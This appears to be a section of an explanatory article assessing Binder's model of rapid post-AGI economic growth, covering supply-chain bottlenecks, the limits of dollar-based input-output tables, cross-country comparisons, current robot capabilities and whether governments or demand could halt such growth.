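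Another reader thought advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, since extra spending may not speed up such a complicated industry. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by starting more production at once. But he also said he had not investigated the question in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger industry in his tables. This is a serious gap, because much of the chip supply chain depends on a few companies.

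### What dollar tables leave out

The model could miss a bottleneck because its tables are in dollars. It treats each dollar of a given kind of machinery as interchangeable, but a fab that needs a particular mirror can't use another of the same price. The model also assumes that doubling the inputs always doubles the output. The equipment data is coarser than the number of industries suggests, since it comes from only about 70 broad groups.

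Binder checked his result with tables for 18 countries. Without robot costs or delays, most have doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years. Ireland's comes out at about seven months only because multinational companies report profits there from factories elsewhere. He leaves Ireland out, but it shows how accounting can look like fast physical growth. The agreement among the other countries shows that the US figures are not outliers, but it doesn't test the method itself, because the tables share the same simplifications.

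The tables also leave out skill, since they list what a chip fab buys but not what its engineers know. Binder addresses this by assuming that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. As evidence that the hardware is good enough, he cites people who farm and weld with simple hook-shaped prostheses.

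Recent evidence is mixed. General AI models have overtaken specialised robot controllers in Playground's ranking, as Binder would expect. But GPT-6 Astra, which is far better at mathematics than most people, failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. The engineer Andy's warning about connecting the parts of an automated workshop and Brooks's doubts about dexterous humanoids are reasons to think that manual skills will come later than cognitive ones, though they don't show that machines can't learn the work.

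### Would governments or customers stop it?

Governments could ban such growth, but Binder thinks a ban would be hard to sustain, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and a country that allowed it would soon be far richer. Suppose two countries start with equal output and can each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests only enough to grow at half that rate, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years.

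This is a good argument against a ban by one country acting alone, but a weaker one if the few countries that control chipmaking ban robots together. A country that welcomed robots might then be unable to get the chips to run them, or ASML's lithography machines to make its own chips. That control would last only until somebody else learned to build such machines.

Some readers of Binder's series asked who would buy so much output. Binder estimates that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. After that, demand could come from military competition or the owners of the machines, but this isn't guaranteed.

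A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), concluded that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood". That is fair, since most of the uncertainty is in its premises.

### Which premises present robots meet

| Premise | Do present robots meet it? |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every task in production | No. They handle rigid, identical parts well, but often fail with cloth, cables and tight fits, and people do nearly all repairs |
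| A robot costs about $30,000 | Partly. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs around $13,500, but full-size humanoids usually cost far more |
| It works around the clock | Partly. An AgiBot robot worked for 140 hours without a break, but many-jointed hands wear out within months |
| It works as fast as a person | Rarely. UBTech's Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive |
| Robots can build robots | No. They help with logistics and a few assembly steps |
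| AI can plan and direct the work | Partly. It writes programs and diagnoses some faults, but still makes physical mistakes |

Robots that are expensive, slow or able to work only short hours would slow growth without preventing it, as Binder's case with tenfold costs shows. Tasks that robots can't do at all are a bigger obstacle. If robots could do everything in a factory except repair its machines, output could grow only as long as there were enough people to repair them.
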